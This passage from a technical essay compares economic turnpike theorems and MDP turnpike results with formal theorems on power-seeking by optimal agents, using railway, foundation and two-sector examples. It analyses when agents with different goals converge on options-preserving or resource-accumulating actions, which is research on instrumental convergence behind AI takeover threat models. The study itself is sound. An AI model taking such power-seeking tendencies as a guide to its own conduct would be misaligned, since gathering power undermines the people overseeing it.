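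This cannot happen in Radner's proof, where a loss of value lowers the upper bound on what any planner can achieve. The example also does not depend on uniform rewards. Every place reachable from the hub is also reachable from the port, so the port has at least as much POWER under any bounded distribution of rewards. Yet the hub is the better first stop for two-thirds of goals whenever the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

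The majority for the hub depends on whether a one-day delay matters. An agent that cares only about its long-run average is indifferent to the delay. By that standard, going to the port is optimal for every goal, because the traveller can still reach her favourite place from there, while going to the hub is optimal for only two-thirds of goals. The published figures come from finding the optimal policy for each discount factor γ and then letting γ approach 1, so the delay always has some weight.

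The 2020 draft offers a correction that makes POWER and optimality agree again in this example. No traveller who starts from home has a strict reason to go through the port to the hub, so the correction ignores that route when calculating POWER. The port then has a POWER of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for the hub. However, this makes the port's POWER depend on where the agent came from, since a traveller who starts in the port may have good reason to take the train to the hub.

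The conflict also disappears at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues show that, for most reward distributions, the action with the larger set leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be average-optimal. They expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The railway with the port is not a fork, because the traveller can reach both towns by either route.

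### Keeping POWER and gaining it

Theorem 17 implies that no action can increase an agent's POWER in a deterministic finite MDP at γ = 1. A very patient agent can still seek POWER, because Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions, not by whether the agent ends up with more POWER than it had before. When the traveller takes the train to the junction, her POWER falls from 4/5 to 3/4, but the move counts as seeking POWER because the train to the village would have lowered it to 1/2.

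A poor agent that can become rich through steps whose outcomes are certain does not gain POWER at γ = 1 by doing so, because whatever it could do once rich, it can already do by getting rich first. This is easy to overlook because the most familiar examples of gaining power involve accumulation. In the small economy with a four-period plan, the planner's capital can double three times, from one unit to eight, while her POWER over the final bundles falls from 44/45 to 42/43, 35/36 and then 9/10.

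The value of a stock behaves differently because it measures what the planner owns now. On the turnpike it grows by a factor of α every period, so it is constant only after division by α^t. A turnpike theorem can therefore describe an economy that accumulates capital for most of a long plan. A theorem about POWER at γ = 1 can describe an agent gathering resources only if gathering them preserves options that the agent would otherwise lose, for instance when it must buy land before someone else does. In the deterministic limit, the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources would have to rest on such cases.

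An agent can also gain POWER by learning, if we measure POWER by the policies the agent knows instead of the best policies that exist. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an enormous number of actions. From the starting state, half of them lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, nearly all the actions lead to the same final state, but two lead to two others.

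At first the agent acts at random, and with uniform rewards its POWER is 1/2, the average reward. After some exploration it knows how to reach three of the five final states, and its POWER rises to 3/4. If it found the two rare actions, its POWER would be 5/6. Until then, it knows how to reach two final states by going left and one by going right, although an agent that knew the whole environment could reach three by going right.

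## What do turnpike theorems for Markov decision processes say about agents with different goals?

Radner's planners care only about the stock they end with, while the agents in the power-seeking theorems care about the states they visit. Operations researchers have proved turnpike theorems for agents with both a running reward and a terminal reward. These theorems show that if the plan is long enough, the terminal reward has no effect on the early actions. Agents with the same running reward can therefore start in the same way even if their terminal rewards are very different.

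### Shapiro's theorem

Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that in an MDP with discounting, any best first action in a sufficiently long finite plan is also a best first action in a plan that never ends. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof of this turnpike theorem, working backwards from the end of the plan.

Let W(s) be the terminal reward in state s, and let W_k(s) be the best total reward from s with k periods left, so that W_0 = W. With one more period available, the agent chooses the action a that gives the most running reward plus discounted future value:

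W_(k+1)(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × (average of W_k over the possible next states)]

Repeating this calculation is called *value iteration*. Let W∞(s) be the best total reward from s when the plan never ends. W∞ satisfies the same equation, with W∞ on both sides, and does not depend on W.

Take two lists of future values that differ by at most d in every state. Whichever list the agent uses, the calculated value of an action changes by at most γd, and so does the value of the best action. Each round of value iteration therefore shrinks the distance to W∞ by a factor of γ or better:

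‖W_k − W∞‖ ≤ γ^k ‖W − W∞‖

where the bars stand for the largest difference in any state.

Now let Δ be the smallest amount by which a non-optimal action falls short of an optimal one in the infinite problem. With finitely many states and actions, Δ is positive. (If every action is optimal, there is nothing to prove.) An agent with k + 1 periods left uses W_k instead of W∞, which changes the value of each action by at most γ^(k+1) ‖W − W∞‖. A non-optimal action might rise by this much while an optimal one falls by the same amount. It still cannot be the best choice if twice the change is less than Δ. Solving for k shows that if K is the number of actions at the end of the plan that may depart from the infinite-horizon optimum, then

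K ≤ ln(2‖W − W∞‖ / Δ) / ln(1/γ)

whenever the right-hand side is not negative. The *turnpike integer* is the number of remaining periods from which the first action is always optimal for an infinite horizon, which is K + 1. (Piunovskiy uses the name for K itself.)

Radner's bound is also the logarithm of a ratio divided by the logarithm of a factor by which something shrinks each period. Neither bound depends on the length of the plan. But Radner's exceptional periods can fall anywhere, whereas Shapiro's all fall at the end. Shapiro's theorem therefore shows that agents with different final aims start out acting alike, which the weak turnpike theorem leaves open. McKenzie called this an "early" turnpike. The early actions are also exactly optimal for the infinite problem, not just within some tolerance.

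The shrinking factor in Radner's theorem, δ, comes from the technology, under which any planner who holds the wrong mix of goods loses value. In Shapiro's theorem it is the agent's discount factor, γ. A terminal reward also has a size, unlike one of Radner's targets, and multiplying a large reward by ten can add about ln 10 / ln(1/γ) periods to the bound, or 22 periods when γ is 0.9.

### A two-state example

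Suppose an agent has two states, L and R, and can stay or switch in each period. It receives a reward of 1 for each period that begins in L and 0 for each that begins in R. The discount factor is 0.9, and ending in R earns a terminal reward of 10.

In the infinite problem the agent should go to L and stay there, so W∞ is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in L and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in R. Ending a period in the wrong state costs 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.9, which is Δ. The terminal rewards are 0 in L and 10 in R, so ‖W − W∞‖ is 10, and the bound is

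ln(20/0.9) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 29.4

The theorem therefore permits departures in the last 29 actions, but only the last action departs. With one period left, the agent goes to R for the terminal reward. This makes L worth 1 + 9 = 10 and R worth 9, the same values as in the infinite problem, so with two or more periods left the agent goes to L.

The bound is loose because it is based on total values, while the agent's choice depends only on the difference in value between L and R. An agent in either state can move to R at the last moment, so the terminal reward raises the value of both states equally. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* draws this distinction in general. Total values converge at the rate of the discount factor, but optimal policies converge as fast as the *relative* values, which are the differences from a fixed reference state. If the terminal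 reward on R were a million, there would still be only one exceptional action, though the bound would allow 138.

The bound can be much tighter when an action is irreversible. On the original railway, for example, the traveller cannot leave the village. Suppose a day in the village is worth 1, a day anywhere else is worth nothing, and the traveller gets a terminal reward of 10 for ending the plan in one particular town. With γ = 0.9, going to the village is better when

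9(1 − 0.9^(T−1)) > 10 × 0.9^T

which holds for plans of eight days or more. In a plan of seven days or less (but at least two), she should go to the town. The formula for K gives 7.6, so it allows seven exceptional actions, exactly the true number. With a terminal reward of a million, it allows 116 and the true number is 110.

### When agents share a running reward

Suppose a group of agents face the same MDP with the same running reward and discount factor, and each state has only one optimal action in the infinite problem. The agents' goals differ only in their terminal rewards, which can be anything no larger than some number M in absolute value. Then ‖W − W∞‖ is at most M + ‖W∞‖ for every agent, so by Shapiro's theorem one K works for the whole group. In a plan of T periods, all of them follow the same policy for the first T − K.

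Permuting a terminal reward among the states does not change its largest absolute value, so the result covers every reward in its orbit. For these agents, the result therefore holds for all permutations, rather than for most of them as in the power-seeking theorems. Because there are no exceptions, the proof does not need the swap that those theorems use to match a minority of rewards with a majority.

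Agents with different goals may all make the same choice even when it closes off their options. Suppose four travellers have the running reward above, and each has a terminal reward of 10 on a different one of the four places to settle. If the plan lasts between two and seven days, three of the four take the train to the junction, as a count of options would suggest. If it lasts eight days or more, all four go to the village, which has the minimum POWER, and three of them permanently lose the chance to end where they most want to. Radner's planners all produce their own targets eventually, but these three travellers cannot leave for theirs on the last day because the village has no onward train.

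The requirement of a single optimal action also matters. Suppose two travellers start at home. Each can go to either of two islands, and must then take a ferry to the other island every day. A day on either island is worth the same, but one traveller wants to end on the eastern island and the other on the western. If the plan has an odd number of days, each should go first to the island she wants to end on, and if it has an even number, to the other one. They therefore disagree about the first trip however long the plan is and however heavily they discount. Both trips are optimal in the infinite problem, so Shapiro's theorem holds, but it doesn't determine which trip each traveller takes. Piunovskiy warns more generally that when two actions tie in the infinite problem, one or the other can be wrong at the first step for every finite horizon.

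### When there is no running reward

If the running reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero in the infinite problem. All actions then tie, so the theorem holds but rules none of them out. The agent only tries to reach the final state it values most, and the discount factor doesn't affect its choices because it multiplies the value of every final state by the same γ^T.

Counting arguments apply to just this case. If the village gives no running reward and the plan lasts at least two days, three of the four travellers take the junction train, however long the plan is. The planners in the small economy with whole units also have only terminal goals, so their first action had to be settled by counting final bundles.

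An arbitrarily small running reward can determine whether agents with different terminal goals agree in long plans. If a day in the village is worth 0.01 instead of 1, the junction is the better first stop for three of the four travellers in plans of up to 44 days, but all four go to the village in plans of 45 days or more. Dividing the daily reward by another hundred delays this change by roughly another 44 days.

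Radner's planners have no running reward, so Shapiro's theorem does not imply Radner's. The planners agree because growth along one ray helps reach every target, and nothing in a finite MDP corresponds to a stock that grows without limit.

### When running rewards differ

The power-seeking theorems permute running rewards, which changes W∞ and with it the policy the agent follows early in a long plan. A traveller who enjoys the coast and one who enjoys the mountains each have their own turnpike. Shapiro's theorem relates each traveller's finite plans only to her own infinite plan, not to the other traveller's plans.

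The turnpike theorem allows a majority in the infinite problem to carry over to finite plans that are long enough. The orbit of a reward function has finitely many members, so one of them has the largest turnpike integer. Suppose an action is the only optimal one for two-thirds of the orbit when plans never end. Then in every plan at least as long as that largest integer, at least two-thirds of the agents take this action first. The agents may have different terminal rewards, as long as those rewards are bounded.

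No such length works for all reward functions, even with the number of states and the discount factor fixed, because Δ can be arbitrarily small. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) constructs MDPs with m states in which value iteration takes more than e^m / ln(1/γ) rounds to find the optimal action. With ten states and γ = 0.9, a plan must cover over 200,000 periods. The bound on K allows such a long delay only if the best two actions are very nearly tied.

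Near-ties also arise when the reward function is fixed and the discount factor varies. Suppose a day in the village is worth 0.9, a day on the coast is worth 1, and there are no other rewards, terminal or running. The coast is better but takes a day longer to reach. In an infinite plan, the traveller should choose the village if γ is below 0.9 and the coast if it is above, and at 0.9 the two are equally good. In a finite plan she should choose the coast only if

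γ^(T−1) < (γ − 0.9) / 0.1

| Discount factor | Remaining periods from which the coast is always better |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 26 |
| 0.901 | 46 |
| 0.9001 | 67 |

The turnpike integer grows without limit as γ falls towards 0.9, but at γ = 0.9 it is 2, because both first trips are then optimal.

Lewis and Paul, in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, show that in all but some exceptional MDPs, the turnpike integer goes to infinity near a specific set of discount factors. They warn people who use a *rolling horizon*, which means planning a fixed number of periods ahead, taking the first action and then planning again. If the discount factor is only an estimate and the true value lies near one of these discount factors, the chosen number of periods may be far too small.

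Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, extend the analysis to MDPs with terminal rewards. They call a discount factor irregular if the optimal policy changes there or another policy becomes equally good. The turnpike integer is bounded on any closed interval without irregular points, but may be unbounded near an irregular point. They also prove that, between irregular points, the integer at a single discount factor can be higher than at nearby ones but not lower, so a planner facing slow convergence may be able to speed it up by changing the discount factor slightly. For sufficiently small discount factors, the turnpike integer is at most the number of states.

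The same difficulty arises for reward functions in Turner's 2020 draft. For any one reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ rises towards 1, so it stays fixed once the agent is patient enough. The draft strengthens this classical result by showing that, in a deterministic MDP with n states, the order of any two visit distributions by value can reverse at most 2n − 2 times. But in some environments no single discount factor is high enough for every reward function. In the railway example, for any γ below 1, a traveller who values the coast at 1 and the village at a number between γ and 1 still chooses the village, and will switch to the coast only at a higher γ. Such travellers become rare as γ approaches 1, so the draft can still describe what happens for most reward functions. Shapiro's theorem concerns one reward function at a time, so it cannot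 set rare goals aside in this way.

### Without discounting

When γ is 1, value iteration no longer shrinks the distance between values, and total rewards can grow without limit. Piunovskiy looks at how much the best total from each starting state grows when the plan gets one period longer. If the gap between the largest and smallest growth tends to zero as plans lengthen, then in long plans the decision rule used at every step, except for a fixed number at the end, is *average-optimal*, meaning that an agent who used that rule for ever would get the highest possible average reward from every starting state.

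The two-state example meets this condition. Without discounting, the best total from L is 0 with no periods left, 11 with one, and 12 with two. From R, it is 10, 10, and 11. Each additional period adds 1 to both totals, and the agent should again go to R only in the last period.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the railway example, if a day in the village is worth 1, the best total grows by 1 a day in the village and does not grow in the towns, so the condition fails. All four travellers still go to the village in plans of twelve days or more, because the daily rewards add up to more than the terminal reward of 10.

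One way to guarantee the condition is to assume that there is some state, and some fixed number of periods J, such that the agent has a chance of being in that state after exactly J periods, wherever it starts and whatever it does. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, use a similar assumption for two players with opposed interests. Some set of next states must always have at least a certain probability, whatever either player does. This has the same effect as discounting, because every period brings a fixed probability that the past stops mattering. They prove that, for any terminal cost, early strategies are close to those of an endless game. Under further conditions, they also prove that the probabilities of the states are close to their long-run values throughout the middle of the game. As worded, their first theorem gives one number of exceptional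 periods for all terminal costs, but the proof supports this only if the costs have a limited spread, since the distance that has to shrink grows with the terminal cost.

An unavoidable state also removes differences in POWER at γ = 1. If a traveller must eventually return to a particular town, her best long-run average reward is the same wherever she starts, because after returning she can still achieve any average that was possible from elsewhere. POWER is an average of these best values, so it is also the same in every state. No action can therefore reduce long-run POWER, and the irreversible choices that reduce it on the railway cannot occur.

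Without some such condition, the turnpike can fail altogether. Piunovskiy's counterexample is a game in which a counter falls until it drops below zero. With one choice of numbers, the safe action gives a reward of 2 and lowers the counter by 2, while the risky action gives 2.2 and lowers it by 2 or 3 with equal probability. The safe action is best at every even number above 0, but the risky action is best at 0 and at every odd number, however high, because its reward is larger. If the turnpike held, the safe action would be best whenever the counter was high, because it yields 1 for each point the counter falls and the risky action yields only 0.88 on average.

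When the counter is odd, the player has a spare point, which can be lost without losing a play. From 7, a safe player passes through 5, 3 and 1 and makes four plays. If a risky first play takes the counter to 4 instead of 5, the player can still make three more. From 6, dropping to 3 instead of 4 loses a play. Safe plays keep an odd counter odd, so the spare point remains until the player uses it or the game ends. The risky action's advantage is 0.2 at 3, 0.1 at 5 and 0.05 at 7, and it keeps halving at higher odd numbers but never reaches zero.

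Piunovskiy rewrites the game as a three-state model in which each period covers three values of the counter. The optimal decisions then alternate forever between two rules, and this alternation is average-optimal even though neither rule is on its own. The cause is *periodicity*. The safe policy moves round a cycle at fixed intervals, so the influence of the ending persists instead of averaging out.

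### What discounting does

Discounting has opposite effects in the different theories. In Shapiro's theorem, heavier discounting makes terminal goals stop mattering in shorter plans. With a daily reward of 1 in the village and a terminal reward of 10 elsewhere, all four travellers go to the village in plans of at least 4 days if the discount factor γ is 0.5, 8 days if it is 0.9 and 11 days if it is 0.99. With no discounting, 12 days are enough.

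Discounting matters much more when different actions lead to the same long-run average. Suppose two towns are both worth 1 a day, but the fare to the first includes a one-time refund of 1 on the day of travel, and ending in the second earns a terminal reward of 10. Travellers bound for the second town switch to the first only when the horizon T is long enough that 10γ^T is less than 1. This requires a horizon of at least 22 days if γ is 0.9, 230 if it is 0.99 and 2,302 if it is 0.999. Without discounting, they never switch. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, a 1995 conference paper, describes MDPs where the number of rounds of value iteration needed for an optimal policy grows even faster as γ approaches 1, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) × ln(1/(1 − γ)).

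In growth models where the planner values consumption along the way, discounting instead weakens the turnpike. Time away from the best steady state reduces later utility, and an impatient planner gives these losses little weight against consumption today. Kolokoltsov and Yang's survey describes theorems in which optimal paths converge to the steady state only if the discount factor is above some threshold, and others in which keeping the path closer to the steady state requires a discount factor closer to 1. Under heavy discounting, a growth model may have no turnpike. Discounting doesn't affect Radner's planners, because it scales the values of all their final stocks by the same factor.

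In the power-seeking theorems, discounting removes the far-sighted agents for whom later options count most. On the original railway with uniform running rewards, the junction is the better first stop when the village's reward is less than (1 − γ) times the junction's reward plus γ times the best town's. The share of reward functions for which this holds is

1/2 + γ/4

It is 62.5 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9, between the extremes of 50 and 75 per cent.

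## Which proof techniques could each theory take from the other?

Radner's planners agree without sharing a running reward, and his proof depends very little on the details of economic goods. It requires a quantity that behaves like the value of a stock, which some decision processes other than economies could also have.

### Value loss for a restricted class of goals

Consider agents that start from the same state s₀ in a deterministic decision process, plan for T periods and care only about the final state. Let v(s) be a positive number attached to each state, such as the agent's wealth there, and suppose that:

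- No action multiplies v by more than α.
- An action that departs from the growth path multiplies v by at most δα, where δ is below 1.
- Every goal's utility in the final state is at most c₂ times v.
- Every goal has some plan that secures a utility of at least c₁α^T v(s₀).

If an agent's best path departs from the growth path in τ periods, then

c₁α^T v(s₀) ≤ final utility ≤ c₂v(s_T) ≤ c₂δ^τ α^T v(s₀)

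The factor α^T v(s₀) cancels, which leaves

τ ≤ ln(c₂/c₁) / ln(1/δ)

For example, suppose several foundations each manage a fund. The best investment grows by 10 per cent a year and every other use of the money by at most 4.5 per cent, so δ is 0.95. One foundation wants as many hospital beds as possible at the end, and another wants as many trees as possible. A pound in the final fund buys at most one unit of what a foundation wants, and a foundation that stays in the best investment can always get at least 0.8 units per pound after fees. The limit is then ln(1.25)/ln(1/0.95), or about 4.35, so each foundation spends at most four years outside the best investment, however long its plan.

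Rescaling a goal's utility multiplies c₁ and c₂ by the same number, so only their ratio matters. An agent that maximises the square root of the number of beds chooses the same path as one that maximises the number itself. The theorem therefore covers any goal that some increasing transformation brings within the bounds. If a foundation needs a hundred beds and has no use for more, no such transformation exists for its goal when plans are long.

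The agent does not have to find the best plan. If it reaches only a share 1 − η of the highest possible utility, the left-hand side of the chain shrinks by that factor and the limit becomes

τ ≤ [ln(c₂/c₁) + ln(1/(1 − η))] / ln(1/δ)

A foundation that gets within 10 per cent of the best result has at most six exceptional years, one that gets half the best result has at most 17, and one that gets only 1 per cent of it has at most 94. In a 1,000-year plan, even the last of these must spend at least 906 years in the best investment. Unlike the result for exact optimisers, this bound depends on the utility scale, because halving the number of beds does not halve its square root.

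If actions have random results, and v grows by an average factor of at most α, or at most δα after a departure, then the same limit holds for a weighted average of the number of departures. Each possible run's weight is proportional to its probability times its final v. Runs that end in near-ruin get little weight, so the theorem barely constrains the agent's behavior in them.

Panek gets a sharper result for a smaller class of goals in a 2023 article in Economics and Business Review. He keeps his ceiling on utility, a fixed multiple of the stock's value, and also assumes that every stock on the turnpike reaches that ceiling exactly. Once the planner arrives at the turnpike, staying there achieves the ceiling, as if c₁ equalled c₂ and the logarithm of their ratio were zero. Panek proves that an optimal path that reaches the turnpike stays there in every later period except perhaps the last.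 The result no longer covers a planner who wants only oxen, because a stock consisting only of oxen gives her more utility for its price than the turnpike's mix does.

A fixed finite MDP cannot sustain the growth that these conditions require. With finitely many states, v has a largest value, but the last two conditions require the final v to be at least (c₁/c₂)α^T v(s₀). If the richest state has a thousand times as much v as the starting state, the foundations' conditions can hold for at most 74 years. If α is below 1, v must keep falling, which becomes impossible once it reaches its lowest value. Only α = 1 allows plans of every length, and then each departure permanently lowers v. Even an agent that acts at random can depart only a limited number of times, so this limit, like the limit on falls in POWER, does not depend on optimality.

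The state space therefore has to grow with the horizon. One can use a separate finite MDP for each T, as in the small economy with whole units, and orbit counting also works in each of these. This avoids a difficulty that Turner and Tadepalli leave open. Their main theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they do not see how to apply it to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

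Radner proved the argument for stocks of goods. The version for decision processes is a new derivation that follows his steps. It is a conjecture that realistic environments contain a suitable v. Wealth is the obvious candidate, but if rich agents can make investments that poor agents can't, their wealth can grow faster, and a single α and δ may not describe both groups.

### A turnpike that moves

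The paths chosen by Radner's planners all approach one fixed ray. But weather, conflict and uneven technical progress can change what an economy can produce, and the best mix of goods may then change too. Keeler (1971), in *A Twisted Turnpike Theorem*, proved that the efficient paths of a long programme still differ very little, as long as the changes in technology stay within bounds. Their common path may change direction over time and may be hard to compute.

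An earlier version, *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler 1970), separates two steps. Under a mild positivity condition, the prices for different efficient paths become nearly the same. For the paths themselves to stay close together most of the time, the technology must also be uniformly curved, so that a small change in prices cannot cause a large change in the cheapest mix of inputs.

A simple case shows why the prices converge. Suppose each industry makes one good, and the good's price next period equals the cost of its cheapest recipe at this period's prices. To compare two efficient plans with different targets, we can divide each good's price in the second plan by its price in the first. Suppose this ratio is 1 for seed and 4 for oxen. One period later, each new ratio lies between two weighted averages of the old ones, where the weights are the inputs' shares in cost. If every input always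 makes up at least 10 per cent of the cost, both new ratios lie between 1.3 and 3.7. The gap between the ratios shrinks by at least a fifth each period, even if the recipes change every period. After ten periods, the relative price of oxen differs between the two plans by at most about a third, and after twenty by less than 4 per cent.

This argument compares the plans with each other, so it needs no fixed destination. McKenzie's value-loss proofs for models that change over time work the same way. They show that optimal paths converge to one another, so the technology does not have to stay constant.

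The limit on departures for a restricted class of goals also holds when the highest possible growth factor varies by period, with α₁ in the first, α₂ in the second, and so on. The product α₁α₂…α_T replaces α^T and cancels in the same way. One δ must work for every period, and each period's fastest growth must lead to a state from which the next period's fastest growth can start. The measure v must therefore take later periods into account. For example, oxen are worth more this year if next year's best process needs them. This is one reason the path is hard to compute. Panek's limit technology avoids the problem, but he concedes in Economics and Business Review that the existence of such a limit may be doubtful, or at least difficult to verify.

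Operations researchers already have part of this theory for MDPs. *A New Optimality Criterion for Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Hopp, Bean and Smith, 1987) studies MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities change over time. The paper calls a strategy optimal if it is the limit of optimal strategies for some sequence of ever longer finite horizons. This definition doesn't require any state or policy to remain the best for ever.

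Iida and Mori (1996), in *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon*, apply this idea to a project that may end at any time, with a probability that varies. They prove that if the project's expected life is finite, any best first action in a long enough finite plan is also a best first action when the end date is random. In one example, the chance of ending changes after the first stage, and a strategy that changes its action then beats every fixed rule, including rules that randomise. The agent's early decisions therefore settle as the plan lengthens, although no fixed rule is best throughout.

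In an MDP, transition probabilities can play the same role as cost shares in the price example. Suppose that for any two combinations of state and action, the probabilities of the next states overlap by at least a tenth, and that two agents have the same running reward but different terminal rewards. Their disagreement about the relative values of states shrinks by at least a tenth with each period back from the end of the plan, even if the rewards and probabilities change from period to period. If the disagreement at the end is 20, and one agent's best action is worth 0.5 more to it than any other, both agents choose that action whenever at least 36 periods remain.

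*Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (1992) supports the same comparison. It shows that a *Doeblin coefficient*, which measures this kind of mixing, reduces the error from planning only a fixed number of periods ahead, much as a discount factor does. The railway has no such mixing, since a traveller who settles in the village has no chance of later being on the coast.

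Ties cause more trouble when the future can change. *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues, 2005) describes an owner who receives an offer of 1 or 2 for an asset each period and pays a holding cost until it is sold. For some values of the costs and probabilities, accepting any offer is exactly as good as holding out for 2. A slight change in the holding cost from some distant date onwards then breaks the tie in one direction or the other. So no matter how many periods ahead the owner can forecast, they cannot determine whether to accept a first offer of 1.

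Growth theorists have proved convergence under changing technology. Hopp and colleagues proved related results for MDPs with a single objective, as did Iida and Mori. The 36-period example is a new application of a standard contraction argument. These techniques extend agreement between agents to changing environments, but not to agents with different running rewards. It remains a conjecture that most reward functions favour a common sequence of moves when the states that offer the most options keep changing.

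### Larger targets and higher investment

Radner's and Keeler's theorems limit how often or how far two plans can differ, but do not determine which planner invests more. In *Dynamic Optimization in Non-Convex Models with Irreversible Investment*, Majumdar and Nermuth (1982) proved that in an economy with one good, a planner who must leave a larger final stock invests at least as much in every period as one with a smaller target, unless the same plan is optimal for both targets.

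The theorem holds for plans of any length. Production can have increasing returns, decreasing returns or a mix of both, as long as more input always gives more output. Technology and tastes can change over time, and some or all of the capital may be impossible to turn back into consumption. The planner has a running reward here, the utility of what she consumes in each period. That utility must be strictly concave, so that an extra sack of grain is worth more to her when she is eating little.

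The proof shows that if a modest planner and an ambitious one start with the same stock, their plans cannot cross. Suppose that at some date the modest planner has 20 sacks invested, which produce 28, and the ambitious one has 10 invested, which produce 15. The modest planner then invests 8 and eats 20, while the ambitious one invests 12 and eats 3.

Now suppose the planners swap investments and then follow each other's original plans. The modest planner invests 12 and eats 16, and the ambitious one invests 8 and eats 7. Together they still eat 23 sacks, but more evenly, so the sum of their utilities rises, from 6.20 to 6.65 if utility is the square root of consumption. One new path ends with the modest target and the other with the ambitious one, so each is feasible for one of the planners. But together the new paths give more utility than the old ones, which is impossible if both original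 plans were optimal.

A similar exchange works if the plans coincide for a while before they cross. If instead the modest planner invests at least as much as the ambitious one throughout, her plan also meets the ambitious target and is optimal for both planners. It follows from the theorem that, if no final stock is required, a planner with a longer horizon invests at least as much as one with a shorter horizon in every period that both plans cover.

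A higher target does not always reduce consumption in every period. Majumdar and Nermuth give a two-period example with logarithmic utility. Suppose the initial stock is 100, each unit invested becomes two units one period later, and the planner must keep at least half of the previous period's capital invested. If the required final stock rises from 50 to 56, first-period investment rises from 100 to 112 and first-period consumption falls from 100 to 88, but second-period consumption rises from 150 to 168. In both cases the final stock is exactly the half of her capital that she must keep. She meets the higher target by investing more in the first period, which also gives her more to consume in the second.

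Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues found a similar pattern in MDPs whose states and actions have a natural order, such as the stock in a warehouse and the level to which the manager refills it. In their model, raising the action adds at least as much reward in a higher state as in a lower one. The next state depends only on the action, and higher actions make higher states more likely. Under these conditions, optimal actions rise with the state.

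The same conditions let us compare agents with different terminal rewards. Suppose two agents share a running reward, and the second agent's terminal reward exceeds the first's by an amount that never falls as the final state gets higher. In the last period, a higher action makes high final states more likely, which benefits the second agent at least as much as the first. The second agent therefore chooses an action at least as high as the first agent's, if both break ties in the same direction. Because higher actions also yield more in higher states, the second agent's advantage going into the last period again never falls as the state rises. The same argument applies to each earlier period.

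This comparison is a new derivation, but each step uses a standard result about maximising functions with this property. It also explains why Majumdar and Nermuth's theorem needs concave utility but not concave technology. If utility is concave, giving up a sack to invest it reduces utility less when output is high, whatever the shape of the production function.

For power-seeking, this would give a prediction about resources without counting goals. If two agents have the same running reward, the one that places more value on ending with resources would hold at least as many throughout, even in a short plan. The prediction applies only when states can be ranked on a single scale, and the four places to settle on the railway have no such ranking. With several goods, a planner who wants more oxen at the end may hold less seed for part of the plan. Extending the result to several resources is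 therefore a conjecture and would need further conditions.

### Counting targets across two sectors

Orbit counting could help growth theory when two sectors grow equally fast. Suppose a planner must put one unit of new capital into either farming or mining and cannot move it later. Capital doubles every period in both sectors. In the last period, farm capital can become wool, milk or grain, while mining capital can only become ore.

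At equilibrium prices, neither sector makes a loss, so value loss cannot determine which one the planner enters. Panek's theorems in Economics and Business Review allow for several equally fast directions of growth. They replace the single ray with a *multilane turnpike*, the set of all mixes that grow at the highest rate, and they hold whichever lane the planner takes.

If each planner wants as much as possible of a single good, three of the four possible targets lead to farming. This extends to planners who assign a value to a unit of each good and add up the values of what they produce. Swapping the value of ore with that of wool, milk or grain turns any valuation that favours mining into one that favours farming, and no two swaps ever produce the same valuation. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that at least three times as many versions of a valuation favour farming as favour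 mining. Including ties, at least three-quarters of every orbit favours farming or is indifferent.

After this choice, which depends on the majority of targets, the planners who enter farming follow an ordinary turnpike. In a plan of 1,000 periods, three-quarters of the single-good planners hold identical stocks until the last conversion, whether they want wool, milk or grain.

The condition of equal growth matters for planners who value several goods. Suppose mining capital grows 1 per cent faster per period than farming capital, and a planner values a unit of wool five times as highly as a unit of ore, and milk and grain at nothing. She chooses farming in a short plan, but mining if capital can grow for 162 periods or more. So swapping values among goods no longer turns every valuation that favours mining into one that favours farming. A planner who values only wool still chooses farming,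 however long the plan, because mining produces no wool.

The choice must also be irrevocable and undivided. If the planner can divide her capital and wants goods in fixed proportions, she puts the same share of it into mining as ore has in her target. Mining then gets more than half of the capital only if ore makes up more than half of the target. At most one of the four goods can make up more than half, so this happens in at most a quarter of each orbit. A planner who must choose one sector but needs both ore and wool gets no complete bundles from either sector.

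Turner and Tadepalli proved the counting theorem, and its application to sectors is a new derivation. Using it to predict investment in a real economy would also require assuming that all ways of assigning values to goods are about equally likely. Prices and trade make this doubtful, since a planner who can sell wool and buy ore has little reason to avoid farming.

### Planners who do not optimise

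Radner's theorem concerns planners who choose the best plan, while retargetability requires only that rearranging the targets can redirect the choice. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same n-to-one majorities for several rules that don't always choose the best option. A *Boltzmann* rule gives each option a probability that rises exponentially with its utility, a *satisficer* picks at random among the options above some threshold, and a *quantiliser* picks at random from a top fraction of them. More generally, they prove the result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

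Suppose a planner uses a Boltzmann rule to choose her final good, and her favourite is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as each of the other three. If she likes ore best, she has a 71 per cent chance of entering mining. If she likes wool best, she has a 90 per cent chance of entering farming. Farming is therefore the likelier choice for three of the four possible favourites. If she is careless enough that her favourite is less than three times as likely as each of the others, farming is the likelier choice even when she likes ore best. In this example, mistakes strengthen the tendency towards the sector with more options.

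The guarantee can be weak for satisficers because it doesn't count ties. In the Pac-Man example with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, an agent that accepts anything worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two of the six versions. In the other four, it is equally likely to live or die. The theorem still holds, because no version makes death more likely than survival.

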